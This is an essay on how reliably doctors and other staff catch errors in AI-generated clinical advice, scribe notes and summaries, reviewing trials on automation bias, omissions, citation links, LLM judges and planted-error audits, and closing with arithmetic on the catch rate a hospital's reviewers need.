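Reviewers are less able to catch a model's errors when they don't already know the answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

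The doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

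The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A tool that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy. But the result is evidence that a training course isn't enough to make people notice errors.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists read correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

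Doctors don't always adopt a model's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors with the chatbot weren't simply copying its assessments. But the comparison pools all cases, so it provides little evidence about the ones where the chatbot was wrong.

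### What edits can show

Many deployers track how much staff edit the model's output, because software can count the edits automatically. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe with 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis. In the notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. Some doctors changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%.

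The doctors also graded a sample of 356 drafts and gave about two-thirds of them full marks, so many of the untouched notes probably needed no changes. A doctor can also rewrite half a note for style and still overlook a wrong dose. In the graded sample, 5.3% of drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The editing figures can't show how many of those errors the doctors fixed.

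Editing doesn't necessarily improve a draft. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google's g-AMIE system interviewed actors playing patients, and doctors then edited and approved its notes. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits, many of which only shortened the notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) compared scribes' drafts with the final notes and found that clinicians added stigmatising terms more often than they removed them.

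Staff don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, often using GPT-4, nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them. This is some reassurance that staff don't send drafts unchecked. It also reduces the benefit, because errors and unnecessary details in the drafts mean more editing for doctors, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) points out.

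### Why missing facts are hard to find

A reviewer can check a statement in a summary by looking it up in the source, but finding an omission means reading the whole source and deciding what the summary should have included. One set of hospital records that Bedi and colleagues used averaged 359 sentences per patient, while the summaries averaged about 36. A reviewer looking for omissions would have to read all 359 sentences, which would take 50 minutes at the pace of the study's unaided clinicians, who worked on shorter documents.

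A note can also look complete when it isn't. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that about a third of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A reader may therefore not notice when a scribe leaves a finding out of the examination section but mentions it in the conclusion.

There is little evidence that people catch fewer omissions than false statements, although *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, concludes that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study caught about half of each, and Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. An omission that reviewers miss is unlikely to be noticed later, because the next doctor to read the note may have no reason to suspect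 that, for example, an allergy is missing.

### Rare errors and busy staff

People detect an event less reliably the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it, according to the human-factors research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see an error that affects 1 note in 1,000 about once every ten weeks.

A better model can leave more errors in the record if doctors catch a smaller share of them. As an invented example, suppose an AI scribe makes 10 errors in every 100 notes and doctors catch 80% of them, which leaves 2. A new version makes only 5, but doctors have come to trust it and now catch 50%, which leaves 2.5. A deployer therefore can't assume that the catch rate for an earlier version still applies.

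Workload also makes checking worse. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients would spend an hour and a half a day editing. A review as long as those in Bedi and colleagues' study would take up all ten minutes that Stanford assumed ChatEHR saves per question.

A hospital can't find out how well its staff catch a model's errors by asking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they had missed hidden defects. Programming differs from clinical work, but a doctor's confidence in her own checking may be just as unreliable.

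### Ways to improve the check

Official guidance on AI scribes generally makes verification by the clinician the main safeguard, but *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that the guidance doesn't define verification consistently. Ontario didn't require a confirmation button. Such a button would record who accepted the note, but a doctor could click it without reading anything.

The most encouraging figures for human review come from speech recognition, where *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. I don't expect review to work as well on a language model's drafts, because their mistakes usually read smoothly, while misheard words often look odd on the page. A hospital could instead have doctors confirm each drug, dose and allergy separately, which would direct their attention to the most dangerous errors. It would need to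 test whether doctors also start to click through these confirmations without reading them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout that cites its sources. When doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

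Links therefore seem to help when people can see that the source doesn't support the answer, and to mislead them when the source appears to support it. The numbers are small, and every doctor saw the links, so the study can't show whether having links is better than having none. Links also can't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to attach them to.

Some organisations add a second reviewer. UC Davis had doctors grade a sample of a scribe's drafts, and filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. This is a quick way to learn which errors the scribe makes, but grading 5% of notes can correct errors only in that 5%. A supervisor checks every reply from Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant. If an adviser and a supervisor each missed 20% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both. In practice more would, because the two are likely to miss the same plausible errors.

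A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in practice notes, a method that can also test an LLM judge. If staff find 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors have to stay out of live records, where a missed one could harm a patient.

Fox and colleagues removed facts from notes and tested whether LLM judges could detect the omissions. Most did little better than chance. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the version that caught the most incomplete notes found 37% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes.

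Bedi and colleagues showed clinicians automatic flags for likely errors in summaries. The flags and the clinicians' own marks together covered 79% of omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians working alone. But the 79% includes every omission flagged on screen, whether or not the clinician acted on the flag. According to GPT-5's check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without the flags. For long documents, the calibrated system had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences to meet its target, which wouldn't save a reviewer much reading.

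### Staff make mistakes too

A deployer could reasonably argue that missed errors are acceptable if staff would make just as many without AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the benefit would disappear only if each new error did nearly five times as much harm as each correction prevented. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each question twice, since the study had no group that did so without AI.

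*AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

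The evidence on written records is mixed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records and 12 in summaries by other clinicians. But UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI scribes' notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes, particularly in thoroughness.

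A hospital can use its own figures to work out how good its reviewers need to be. Suppose 10% of the notes that doctors write themselves contain a serious error, compared with 20% of the scribe's drafts, and that editing introduces a new error into 1% of notes. Assuming no more than one error per note, the scribe matches the doctors when

20% × share missed + 1% = 10%.

Reviewers have to catch at least 55% of the serious errors. If they catch 80%, 5% of final notes would contain a serious error, half the doctors' own rate. If they catch 47%, 11.6% of final notes would contain one, and patients would be slightly worse off than before the hospital bought the scribe.
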